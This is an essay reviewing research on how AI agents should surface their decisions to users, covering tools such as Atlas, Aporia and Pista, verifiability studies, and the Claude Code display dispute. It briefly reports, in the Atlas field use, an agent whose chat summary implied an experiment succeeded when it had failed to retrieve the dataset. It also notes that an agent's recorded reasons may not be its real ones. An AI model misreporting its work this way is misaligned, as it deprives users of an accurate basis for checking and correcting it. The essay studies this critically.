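A list of the options considered still can't replace the chance to ask questions. Miller imagines a program that identifies spiders, insects and similar animals in pictures. It explains that it labelled an image a spider and not a beetle because the animal has eight legs. The user points out that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that its only function is to classify arthropods. No list of its options would have included an octopus, so the user had to raise it, and learned something about the program's limits by doing so.

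### Atlas and its tree of decisions

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *Atlas*, a workspace that displays an agent's alternatives, for researchers who leave an agent running for hours and return to the results. They give the example of an agent investigating why models do better on some tests, but not others, when they write out their reasoning. By the next morning, the agent has processed more than 120 papers and run 46 experiments. It has narrowed six families of models to two and adopted a scoring threshold that discarded partially correct answers. Either choice could affect the conclusion, and the researcher would have to find both in the text the agent produced over those hours. Researchers whom Suh and colleagues interviewed before building Atlas said this difficulty was familiar.

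Atlas displays the agent's work as a tree, with the research goal at the root and each node below it representing one turn. The branches show directions the agent pursued, directions it left open for later, and directions it ruled out, each of these last with a recorded reason. Clicking a node opens a card describing what the agent did, how the step was meant to advance the goal, and which papers, hypotheses, experiments or findings belong to it. Researchers can also follow a link from a finding back to the decisions behind it. A canvas shows the same outputs in six other arrangements, including a table, a timeline and a graph.

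Suh and colleagues describe how an imaginary researcher, Paul, might use this. Paul has asked the agent why models that look up documents before answering fail on long reasoning tasks, and he notices that it gathered few papers on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The tree shows that the agent identified six directions and pursued three. It ruled out the one that interests him because the question was underspecified given the available literature. Paul marks it as worth revisiting. He then opens an experiment behind a finding that the agent rated high-confidence and sees that the agent counted only exact matches as correct, which he considers too strict for open-ended answers.

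To test the design, Suh and colleagues compared Atlas with a standard workspace that had a chat panel beside a document viewer. Each of 14 researchers supplied two questions from their own work, and an agent investigated each question for about 84 minutes on average. The researchers then reviewed one investigation in Atlas and the other in the standard workspace, for 20 minutes each and in varying order. An average investigation contained 22 deferred options and six that the agent had ruled out.

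Participants used a seven-point scale to rate decision transparency, meaning whether they could tell what the agent chose, why, and what it considered but didn't pursue. The median was 6.0 for Atlas and 3.8 for the standard workspace. Median workload, on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it. Of the 14 participants, 13 found Atlas less work.

The standard workspace's log contained the same pursued, deferred and ruled-out paths, and participants could ask the agent about them, but one participant found a declined path "much more difficult to identify" there. Mentioning alternatives somewhere in a long transcript evidently does little to show them to people. Once they could see the paths, eight participants treated them as possible next steps. One, who noticed that the agent had tested only two of its four or five hypotheses, planned to test two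 of the others.

All of these figures are ratings, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that these don't establish whether Atlas makes checking more accurate or research better. Some details of the study also probably favoured Atlas. One of the three questions on decision transparency was about directions the agent didn't pursue, which the tree makes prominent. In the review tasks, participants also had to mark the points where the agent considered different options and find a decision they would have made differently. People without those instructions might never look at the alternatives. And because Atlas added the canvas as well as the tree, we can't tell from the comparison how much of the lower workload was due to seeing the alternatives.

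Some participants found the two workspaces about equally useful for deciding whether the findings addressed their research goal. This is a little disappointing, because showing alternatives is supposed to help people make a similar judgement about quality.

Six of the participants later used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset for an experiment, although the chat summary had suggested that the experiment ran successfully. This was a useful correction, but whether the agent did the work is a matter for a compliance check. Two participants looked for the reasoning behind a branch and found only the branches. Suh and colleagues conclude that the tree should also record the criteria for each decision, including why an option fitted the research goal. In MacLean and colleagues' notation, these two users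 had the options without the criteria, so they could see what the agent had set aside but had little basis for judging whether it should have.

### The labour of keeping records

The main objection to design rationale has always been that someone has to stop designing to write down reasons, and then has to keep the record up to date. The benefit often goes to someone else, such as a developer who inherits the system years later. Researchers call this the capture problem, and it is the usual explanation for why people tended to give up keeping such records. Figures on how many gave up are hard to find, but *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) notes that reviews of rationale tools have stressed the burden of writing and maintaining the records by hand.

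Even *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, which favours recording the reasons for design decisions, accepts that a complete record is neither possible nor desirable. Designers make some decisions unconsciously, so the reasons have to be reconstructed afterwards. Many other decisions are obvious to any competent designer or make little difference to the result, and recording them all would take too much effort away from the design.

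Agents remove most of the work of writing decisions down. *AssumptionMiner* presents a system that automatically records small assumptions while a model generates code, including routine ones too numerous for a person to write up. *Work Agents* (2026) describes storing each decision with the goal it serves, the constraints that applied and references to the evidence. That list does not include rejected alternatives, though a system could presumably store them too.

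Swartout had a similar idea in 1981. His program XPLAIN generated the digitalis adviser from general medical facts and principles, and kept a trace of how it had derived each part. When a doctor asked for a justification, XPLAIN could look it up in that trace. But somebody first had to put the medical knowledge into a form the program could use, which isn't necessary with a language model.

A record that is easy to write still doesn't help if the agent writes it too late. *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (2026) had language models recover decisions from saved changes to code, and found that the results often left out the rationale. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that asking a model to invent a rationale afterwards is different from re-evaluating a decision against the inputs recorded at the time. It recommends storing those inputs,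 along with any rejected alternatives that the system represented.

An agent can lose the record of its reasons during a single task. On long tasks, the software around a model shortens the earlier record to make room for new work, which is called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) tested several compaction methods with a coding agent. One method left out the reasoning in which the agent had stated a decision, but the agent kept to the same direction in 40 of 70 runs because its later comments and actions were based on that decision. With another method, the agent could see that it had read a file but not what it had concluded from it. If a user asked such an agent for its reasons at the end of the task, it would have to infer them from its own behaviour, much as an outsider would.

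An agent also can't list an alternative that it never considered. The agent that priced the aquarium tickets assumed that every pupil was a state resident. If it never considered other possibilities, its record would have had no entry about residency. People can also ask for too many alternatives. Atlas's instructions require the agent, at some stages, to name two or three deferred paths unless only one path is plausible. Some of the 22 deferred options in an average investigation may therefore be there because the instructions required them, and a researcher looking at the tree can't tell which ones the agent seriously weighed.

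*Making Software Meaningful* points out that users must judge an agent's conduct from a record largely produced by the agent itself, and that the recorded reasons may not be the real ones. For agents that run experiments on code, it proposes, among other things, that an agent be allowed to commit a change only after linking it to a hypothesis formed in advance. Measurements would have to come from running the code, not from the agent's description. Rules like these make it harder for an agent to make its account look neater afterwards, although it could still leave out the reason that mattered most.

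Automatic records also leave the user with more to read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions against logging every fragment of output, which produces thousands of events with no clear decision among them. The owner of the events site used five words to ask for a search box, but even a well-organised record of every small assumption in the code behind it could run to many pages. A person or program would have to pick out the nightly update as the entry worth showing, which would require some idea of how often organisers cancel.

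## The case for showing only what helps people check the result

The owner of the events site used an agent to save time. Reading a record of every choice behind the search box would use up much of the time saved, and most entries would cover details that don't matter to the owner, such as file names. Some people therefore argue that an agent should show far less, and that an explanation is worth the reader's limited attention only if it helps them check whether the result is right.

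People who build agents already limit what they review by hand. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted in July 2026 that one AI tool accounted for 65% of the product engineering changes made by the team behind Claude Code. The team still reviews critical changes by hand but increasingly leaves the "outer layers" of the product to automated review.

Useless explanations can also do harm. Several experiments have found that people trust an AI's advice more when it comes with an explanation, and in one of them this happened regardless of the explanation's quality. A page of reasons that the owner can't check may therefore be worse than no reasons.

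### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Researchers once hoped that people would make better decisions with an AI's advice if the AI explained it. Ideally, a person and an AI together would do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Most experiments didn't find this. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps produce complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

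They give two examples in which an AI explains its answer by highlighting text. In the first, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, so the person can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, the AI has to decide whether a film review is positive. It says yes and highlights some praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, which may well have led the AI to its answer, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. To discover the mistake, a person would have to read the whole review, and then they wouldn't need the AI.

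Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people check the AI's answer, usually because it only showed which words or facts had influenced the AI most. In 21 of these, people working with the AI did not outperform the better of the two alone. In the other three they did, but they also did when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five comparisons where the explanation did let people check the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

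The pattern may be too neat. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after the results were public, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of opinion. In two of the five successes, people could also question the AI, which may have helped them in ways other than verification. Still, the 24 other comparisons are hard to dismiss, and they cover tasks as different as setting bail, predicting house prices and treating sepsis.

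The argument depends on checking an answer being easier than finding one. Finding a way through a large maze takes a long search, but checking a path that someone has drawn takes seconds. When checking is this easy, even a bad AI can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let the person recognise a correct answer. The person accepts the AI's answer in that 10% of cases and does the rest alone, which gives an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

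On this account, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps people check the result. A reason that an AI made up afterwards can still help if it directs the reader to something they can check, while even a completely honest description of how the AI reached its answer may not help. Suppose the agent writes that it chose a nightly index for reliability. An owner deciding whether to keep the index would gain little from knowing whether that was the true reason, and more from a way to find out how long cancelled concerts stay in the results.

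Fok and Weld limit their claim to cases where an AI recommends something and a person makes the final decision. They accept that describing an AI's reasoning may help people debug or audit it. People who use agents often do some deciding and some debugging. The owner has to decide whether to accept the finished search box, but may also want to correct the agent halfway through, and information that helps with the correction may not help with the decision.

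### The effort of checking

An explanation that people can check is useful only if they check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that much overreliance occurs because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes about as long as doing the task, people have no reason to check it instead of accepting the answer.

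They tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested one and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and it went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. They measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

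The highlighted path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, as Vasconcelos and colleagues expected, since people could easily find the exit themselves. They expected it to help in 25 by 25 mazes, but it didn't. In 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the AI's answer.

The form of the explanation mattered too. Listing the path in words beside the maze ("left, up, right" and so on) gave participants the same information as highlighting it, but didn't reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted none of the wrong suggestions, although only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last experiment, participants gave up more of their pay for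 a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

An agent's trace is much like the written directions. It lists the step that schedules the nightly update accurately and in order, but the owner would have to work out what that step leads to. The maze experiments were unusually favorable to explanations, though, because each maze had one correct exit and every mistake showed up as a line through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know how far their results extend to open-ended tasks without a correct answer. The maze experiments also don't count as separate support for Fok and Weld, who include the maze task among their five successes.

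### When reading pays

A small model puts these ideas together. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Reading an explanation pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that a choice is wrong for the user, d is the chance that reading reveals this, L is the loss if the mistake stands, and c is the cost of reading.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the nightly update is wrong for the events site (p = 0.1). If the owner discovers this late, repairs and apologies will take ten hours (L = 10). Reading the agent's explanation takes 15 minutes (c = 0.25). If reading has a 50% chance of revealing the problem (d = 0.5), it saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 hours, twice the time it takes. If that chance is only 10% (d = 0.1), reading saves an average of 0.1 hours, or six minutes, and the owner would do better to spend the 15 minutes on something else. Reading breaks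 even at d = 0.25.

d is likely to be low with a raw trace, because the owner can easily miss the scheduling line or fail to see what it means. The agent's stated reasons may not help either, because bad choices often have good reasons behind them. A nightly batch, for example, really is simple and robust. Fok and Weld call such explanations "plausible but wrong" and think they are the main reason explanations so rarely expose an AI's mistakes. A trace also can't show an alternative that the agent never considered.

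A well-chosen test raises d. The agent could add a dummy concert to the events site, cancel it at noon and report that it was still in the search results at six. Even an owner who doesn't know what an index is would see the problem. A message that all tests passed is much weaker evidence, since the tests may not cover the choice in question, as often happened in Mitsui's experiment.

Sources can do the same, as the sentence about Ulm did for Einstein's birthplace. The teacher in the aquarium example looked at the source and confirmed the price. If the agent had quoted the price with its residency condition, the teacher would have quickly remembered the pupils from out of state.

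Comparisons matter most when the question is which option is best. Fok and Weld imagine a maze where the task is to find the nearest of three exits. A path to the recommended exit proves that a person can get there, but not that the other exits are farther away. They conjecture that this explanation would not help people much, and that showing the shortest path to all three exits would. They haven't tested this, but it seems right, and it brings their argument closer to the case for showing alternatives than it first appears, because people can't check that a choice was the best available without seeing the other options.

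The model also shows why an agent shouldn't list everything, even in a form that people can check. Suppose the agent writes a note saying that cancelled events stay in search until the next morning. The note takes a minute to read and has an 80% chance of alerting the owner to the mistake. With p and L as before, it saves 0.8 hours on average. Now suppose the agent writes 50 such notes, and the other 49 concern choices that could hardly hurt anyone. The owner has to read through them all to find the one about cancelled events, which takes 50 minutes, or 0.83 hours, slightly more than the notes save.

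The inequality leaves out false alarms. Fok and Weld point out that an AI can be right for the wrong reason, so a careful reader may reject a good answer or, at best, have to solve the problem from scratch. The inequality also leaves out anything the user learns from reading that could help next time. Nobody knows p or L in advance, especially for choices they haven't thought of. The agent can estimate both values when it decides what to show, but it often lacks the fact that makes a choice wrong for this user.

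### What Claude Code stopped showing

In February 2026, Anthropic applied something like this reasoning to Claude Code, and many of its users objected. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) reported that the program had started showing less detail about the files it was reading, searching or changing. Developers now saw lines such as "Read 3 files" instead of file names.

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, defended the change on the forum Hacker News, writing that users don't want to "drown in a sea of log output" to pick out what matters. When Claude Code first came out, its model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 its model, Opus 4.6, often ran for minutes, hours or days, and produced far more output than a text window could comfortably hold. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month, and Cherny said most users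 preferred it, though he gave no figures.

Most of the developers who objected had a specific use for the file names. One, the chief technology officer of a company with a large shared codebase, said files containing the word "payment" could belong to different parts of the business. This developer wanted to see in the first three seconds that Claude was looking in the right place, and was then happy to turn to other work. Another had often used the names to tell when to interrupt and supply missing context. A third asked of the file count, "How can it help me redirect the model?"

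By the inequality, these developers have a good case. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has started on the wrong files, a glance at the file names reveals this half the time, and a wrong start wastes ten minutes. Showing the names then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 600 = 15 seconds, and reading them takes perhaps three. A count of files is quicker to read, but it reveals almost nothing, so it isn't worth the time. Anthropic was probably right that users needed to see less, but it removed one of the few lines that many of them were checking.

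Much of this value comes from timing. The file names are useful because the user sees them at the start, when one sentence is enough to correct the agent. The user can learn little from them about whether the finished code is good, and they might be useless an hour later.

Anthropic brought the file names back, but only in verbose mode, an existing setting. It changed that mode to show full file paths without the model's reasoning, and Cherny promised that the next release would also remove the full output of subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task). The default display stayed condensed. Some developers still found verbose mode too wordy and asked for a simple switch to show only file names.

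One developer used a screen reader, a program that reads the display aloud. Sighted users can skip lines that don't interest them, but this developer had to listen to every line, and described the choice as "no information" or "all information". Cherny replied that the revised verbose mode should provide the middle option. The same text takes some people much more effort to read than others, so a single default is unlikely to suit everyone.

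Offering a setting may also help fewer people than expected. Anthropic lowered the default for a different Claude Code setting, which controls how much effort the model puts into a task. It then added notices telling people they could change the setting, but found that most kept the default. If people treat display settings the same way, most of those who would benefit from seeing file names will never turn them on.

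Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, a document from the makers of a rival coding tool, notes that Claude Code never hides a request for permission, even in its condensed display. This fits the principle well, since the user has to make a decision before the agent can continue.

The second dispute was about the model's reasoning text, which Claude Code had also stopped displaying. In April 2026 Cherny said the company hid it because "most people don't look at it". He said the change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself, and made Claude Code faster because the system no longer had to summarize the reasoning. Users could turn the summaries back on.

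Several users replied that they did look at Claude's reasoning. One stopped Claude whenever its reasoning went in the wrong direction, then used the text to work out what had gone wrong. Another often noticed while reading that the original request had left out an instruction. A third used a program that monitored the reasoning for certain words. This user took "pragmatic" as a sign that Claude was about to settle for a poor fix, so when the word appeared, the program interrupted and told Claude to do the correct one.

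Other users thought the text was a poor guide. One had often seen Claude write "confusing off-track nonsense" in its reasoning and then do the right thing anyway. Interrupting it then would have wasted a good run, a kind of false alarm that the inequality leaves out. Another argued that developers should review the code instead, because it is always a better record of what the agent did.

People who complain on a forum aren't a random sample, and Cherny may well be right that most users never read the reasoning. But it can still help those who do. The user who discovered a missing instruction was checking the model's interpretation against the request, and might not have noticed the omission as soon from the finished code. The case for showing file names is easier to make because they are short and appear early, and a developer who knows the project can quickly tell whether they are the right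 ones.

### Checking a choice when several are valid

All of this assumes that there is something to verify, and with an open-ended task there may not be. Updating the index at night and updating it on every change are both sound ways to build a search feature, and no test will show that one of them is correct. The owner needs to know whether the choice fits the site's purpose.

Fok and Weld draw on psychologists who studied how groups solve problems. On a mathematical puzzle, a group needs only one member with the right answer, because that person can demonstrate it to the rest. The psychologists contrasted such tasks with "judgmental" ones, which involve evaluation or taste and have no demonstrable answer. On these, a group succeeds by reaching agreement. Fok and Weld count loan decisions as judgmental, and many of an agent's choices seem to be judgmental too. If explanations are useful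 only for verification, and these choices can't be verified, the argument seems to imply that an agent has nothing useful to say about the choices where its user's opinion matters most.

The best reply is that a judgement about fit usually rests on facts that people can check. Some are consequences of the choice, such as "Cancelled events stay in search until the next morning." The agent can demonstrate this, and the owner knows what it would mean for someone on the way to a concert. Others are assumptions about the user, such as "I assumed that events rarely change at short notice," which the owner is better placed than the agent to check. Neither statement proves that the nightly update is a bad choice, but with both, the owner can decide without technical knowledge whether a day of outdated results is acceptable in return for a system that breaks less often.

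The same approach works for some disagreements between data analysts. Gao and Xiao's agents disagreed about whether trading in a fund had risen or fallen, because some measured it in dollars and others in shares. A reader who sees both figures and a note that the fund's price rose can check each figure and decide which measure answers their question. An account of why one agent preferred dollars would be longer and less useful.

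This reply stretches the original argument. Fok and Weld wrote about verifying that an AI's recommendation is correct, and a user who checks a consequence has verified only one of its effects. The agent also chooses which consequences to mention, and it could accurately describe the speed of the new search while leaving out the cancelled concerts. An owner who doesn't know another option exists may mistake even a well-chosen consequence for an unavoidable fact about search engines. A few more words would fix that, such as "unless the index updates on every change, which is more likely to break".

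An agent can also show the consequences of the path it took much more easily than those of the paths it rejected. It can measure how its own search feature behaves. But if it dropped a research direction on the first evening, as happened to the imaginary researcher in the description of Atlas, it can't report what it would have found by pursuing that direction. It can offer a prediction, but the researcher has no quick way to check it.

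Sometimes users can't judge a result because they don't know their own preference. An owner who has never thought about how up to date the results should be can confirm that cancelled events stay up overnight and still not know whether that is a problem.

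## The case for leaving the important choices to the user

By the time an agent explains why it chose a nightly update, it has installed Elasticsearch, copied the site's events into it and perhaps built other features on top. The owner can still object, but the agent would then have to redo much of the work. Some people therefore think an explanation given after the choice comes too late, even if it lists the rejected options or offers a good test of the result. They want the agent to stop before it commits to anything important, set out the options with the evidence for each, and let the user choose.

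The best argument for leaving the important choices to the user is that the user and the agent know different things. The owner of an events site knows how often organisers cancel on the day, and the agent knows how search indexes work. If the agent asks how soon a cancelled event should disappear from search, it can combine the owner's knowledge with its own before anyone builds anything.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

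In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any other option you raise. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster. He thinks most AI systems that advise people resemble Bluster, and he proposes "evaluative AI", which would resemble Prudence.

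One of his examples is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. Out of seven possible diagnoses, it highlights the three it rates as likely. The doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma, and sees that the lesion's colour and scarring support it, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor can examine the other two in the same way before making the diagnosis.

In his earlier work, Miller supported telling people why an AI chose one option over another. He now regards that as a form of persuasion, because such explanations give only the evidence for the AI's choice. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

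Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, which excludes most of what a coding agent decides. He also accepts that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing it takes effort. He says the method doesn't help people work out how much each outcome matters to those it affects, which was the hard part of the decision about the nightly update.

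Tests of the idea have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) had 302 people judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI helping them predicted the wrong price for half the houses. People who saw a recommendation and the evidence for it agreed with the AI's wrong predictions 74% of the time. People who saw the evidence on all three prices, but no recommendation, agreed with them 53% of the time. This second group also disagreed with slightly more of the AI's correct predictions (24% against 18%), but their estimates were a little better overall.

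Another group saw only the evidence behind the AI's prediction, without the prediction itself. They agreed with its mistakes about as rarely (54%) but disagreed with 41% of its correct predictions. Hiding the recommendation seems to have reduced overreliance, while evidence on every option helped people agree with the AI when it was right. The evidence could still mislead them. For one house it pointed to the wrong price, and in a smaller follow-up everyone who saw that evidence for all three prices chose the wrong one.

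*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Kornowicz asked 375 people to estimate how likely it was that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. One group could click two buttons to see the evidence for and against. Their estimates were no better than those of people working alone, and each one took them about ten seconds longer. Only 63% opened the evidence in every round. Le and colleagues showed some of the evidence on the screen from the start, which may partly explain their better result.

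The most recent test suggests that a recommendation can change how people decide without changing how often they are right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy was about the same with and without AI help. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said yes, while people who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as people working alone. Exploring the evidence this way also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a bare recommendation. Benk and Miller call the lower standard a hidden bias, though it wasn't obviously harmful here, because people working alone were very reluctant to say yes.

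All of these tasks had right answers, so they are a limited guide to design choices. But if recommendations lower people's standards there too, the effect would be harder to notice, because nobody can score the owner's decision about the nightly update as right or wrong.

### Aporia and its bank of decisions

Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, built an assistant that asks programmers about design choices before it writes any code. It works as follows:

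1. The programmer types a goal, such as restricting who can see the details of a paper submitted to a conference.
2. The agent reads the existing code and displays yes/no questions, five at a time. One is "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" Clicking on it brings up the reasons for each answer and links to the relevant code.
3. The programmer answers, and can add a comment, for example that reviewers shouldn't see authors' names either. The programmer can also dismiss a question or add a decision that the agent didn't ask about.
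4. Aporia stores each answer in a Decision Bank, a list that the programmer can edit at any time, and writes a set of tests for it.
5. When the programmer is satisfied with the list, the agent writes the code and runs the tests.

A conventional agent might mention hidden reviewers halfway through a long plan, and the programmer could approve the plan without noticing there was a decision to make. Aporia also partly fixes the main weakness of detailed instructions, which is that people can write them only for choices they foresee. Its questions can raise choices they didn't foresee, and its tests turn part of the later review into a compliance check.

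Kasibatla and colleagues had 14 programmers add one feature to a conference website with Aporia and another with Claude Code, spending 25 minutes on each. Both tools ran the same model. With Aporia, participants made about three times as many decisions, and nine of them said it had raised points they hadn't thought of. The higher count comes partly from the method, since every click on "yes" counted as a decision, while the researchers had to divide participants' messages to Claude Code into decisions by hand.

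A better measure is how well the programmers understood what they had built. After each task, they described the site's new rules from memory, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code. One programmer wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when they could open the paper itself. The programmers made such mistakes in 4.7% of the rules they described after using Aporia and 12.1% after using Claude Code. They reported about the same workload with both tools.

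The comparison did not measure whether the designs were good, and a programmer can fully understand a bad access policy. The tests were also less useful than Kasibatla and colleagues had expected. Eleven participants said they didn't always engage with the tests that either tool wrote, and many simply used the Decision Bank to remember what they had decided.

On the events site, the same method might produce these entries:

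| Question | Owner's answer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Should a cancelled event disappear from search within a minute? | Yes, organisers often cancel on the day | Cancel a dummy concert, search a minute later and expect no result |
| Should the closest match come first, even if it is weeks away? | Yes | Search for "jazz" and expect next month's festival above tonight's quiz |

The first answer rules out the nightly update and makes PostgreSQL more attractive, because it can update the index in the same step as the event. The owner can give that answer without knowing what an index is.

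However, Aporia would not record a decision about the library, because it handles only decisions about behaviour that a test can check. Visitors might see the same results with or without the library, but the owner would still have to deal with its updates and security fixes. Aporia also treats decisions as mostly independent, whereas here the answer about cancelled events affects which database makes sense. Kasibatla and colleagues suggest that follow-up questions, or a graph of how decisions depend on each other, could help.

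### An agent that pauses in a spreadsheet

An agent can also let the user make choices during the work. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) gave eight people an early prototype that worked out restocking orders for a food warehouse, describing each step and waiting for the user before continuing. Participants liked this, but one pointed out that the agent didn't explain why it picked an option when "there were multiple options". Three wanted to ask it follow-up questions. Five hesitated to change a step because they couldn't tell how that would affect later ones. All eight wanted help noticing what to question.

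The finished agent, Pista, first shows its plan and an editable list of decisions the user may care about, such as how to handle missing values. It then pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user can read an explanation, see the formula, ask a question or request a change. If the change affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

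Sabouri and colleagues tested Pista on 16 people, who each did one financial task with it and another with a version that just made the changes and summarised them. The results barely differed. Participants completed 53% of the required parts with Pista and 50% without it, and the number of problems found per session was 2.12 with Pista and 1.75 without. But with Pista, participants gave clearly richer explanations of what the agent had done, and their prompts were less than half as long. Fifteen of the 16 used the branches.

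Participants also trusted Pista more, and one "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking its work. Sabouri and colleagues think this trust was justified because people had watched the agent build the result. That seems too generous, since participants completed only about half of the required parts. Taking part in the work may make people more confident in the result without making it much better.

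The study also provides little evidence about open-ended choices. A financial analytics expert had confirmed that both tasks were unambiguous, so participants mostly had to catch errors. A user making an open-ended choice, such as whether to count refunds as lost sales, would need the agent to explain the options as well as the formula.

### How professional developers divide the work

Many experienced developers already keep the important choices for themselves. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 of them work with agents and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. Of those observed, all 11 who were building new features controlled the design, either by writing a plan themselves or by revising one from the agent. Two who were working outside their usual field let the agent lead the coding, but still rejected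 packages it tried to install.

Huang and colleagues counted how many survey respondents described agents as suitable or unsuitable for various kinds of work:

| Work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Writing routine starter code | 25 | 0 |
| Brainstorming | 11 | 5 |
| Planning a single feature | 6 | 3 |
| High-level planning, such as a system's architecture | 13 | 23 |
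| Choosing technologies | 1 | 4 |
| Work that needs knowledge of the business or field | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

These developers seem happy for an agent to help them think about a choice, but much less happy for it to make the choice. Some used it rather like Miller's Prudence. One observed developer told the agent to challenge their proposed plan, and a survey respondent who planned with agents said they "help me avoid blind spots".

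The counts come from free-text answers, so they cover only the people who happened to mention each kind of work, and only five mentioned choosing technologies. Respondents were also judging 2025 models, and Huang and colleagues expect the list of suitable tasks to change. The answers about replacing human decisions may hold for longer, because some developers felt responsible for the result however good the agent was, and one personally reviewed everything for that reason.

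The survey did not compare the developers' designs with those of agents, so we can't conclude that the developers would make these decisions well just because they want to make them. The developers also had at least three years of professional experience. The owner of the events site couldn't take over the architecture as they could, even with the same wish to stay in control.

### When questions cost too much

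Someone who asks for a search box in five words probably doesn't want to answer many questions about it. Four of Aporia's 14 users found some of its questions irrelevant, and one complained that they were "too detailed" or "too obvious". Another admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Clicking yes this way may be worse than letting the agent choose, because the Decision Bank then presents the agent's suggestion as the programmer's own decision.

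An agent can reduce this problem by asking only when the answer is likely to be worth the trouble. The best questions are about things the user knows and the agent doesn't. With the same invented numbers, a one-minute question about cancelled events would save about as much time as a one-minute note about them. Choosing the wrong database could waste as much time, but most site owners don't know which one to use, so asking them would rarely help.

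The agent still has to think of a question before it can ask the user, and the agent that bought the aquarium tickets may never have noticed that it was making an assumption about residency. Kasibatla and colleagues consider finding the critical decisions an open problem. Letting users add their own decisions helps only with the ones they think of.

Stopping to ask the user can also delay the work. If an agent asks a question at midnight and its user returns at eight, a question that takes one minute to answer has delayed the work by eight hours. The studies of Aporia and Pista provide little evidence about this delay, because participants stayed with the tool throughout each session. Asking everything at the start avoids the delay, but the agent may not discover an important choice until it is well into the work. It could then make a provisional choice and continue, if that choice is easy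 to reverse.

Some people will reasonably decide that the questions aren't worth answering. Many of Aporia's users said they would prefer its approach when they were unsure what they wanted or the task was critical, and an ordinary agent when they had clear goals or only needed a small edit. The owner of an archive of past events doesn't care how often the index updates, so even one question about it wastes their time.

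Users can also state the relevant facts before they leave the AI to work. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, gave research agents pairs of requests that differed in one fact about the user. In one pair, the user was a student planning a two-week backpacking trip through Southeast Asia, male in one request and female in the other. The agents then worked without further contact with the user.

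AI judges scored how far each pair of outputs differed in the way the changed fact would suggest, from 0 for no consistent difference to 1 for a complete one. The average was 0.83 for the final recommendations but only 0.15 for the agents' search requests. Liu and colleagues caution that the two scores don't measure strength on a common scale. The judges could also classify only 63% of the pairs of final reports, and the human checks on their labels come from an audit of just 13 items.

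Even so, the result suggests that agents use what people tell them before leaving, and that one sentence can change the advice considerably, which makes a missing fact more worrying. Liu and colleagues did not test what agents assume when nobody supplies the fact, or whether asking for it would help. But an agent that doesn't know something relevant about the traveller has to guess or write advice that covers both cases, and a user watching its searches might not be able to tell which it was doing.

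The hardest objection to answer is that people often don't know what they want until they see it. Three of the eight people in the early spreadsheet study struggled to turn their goals into instructions, and Sabouri and colleagues admit that Pista's suggestions fall short when users don't know their goals. The owner of the events site may answer the question about cancelled events and regret it a few days later. Forcing an early decision can also make it harder to change course, as three of Aporia's users found when they tried to redirect the system partway through.

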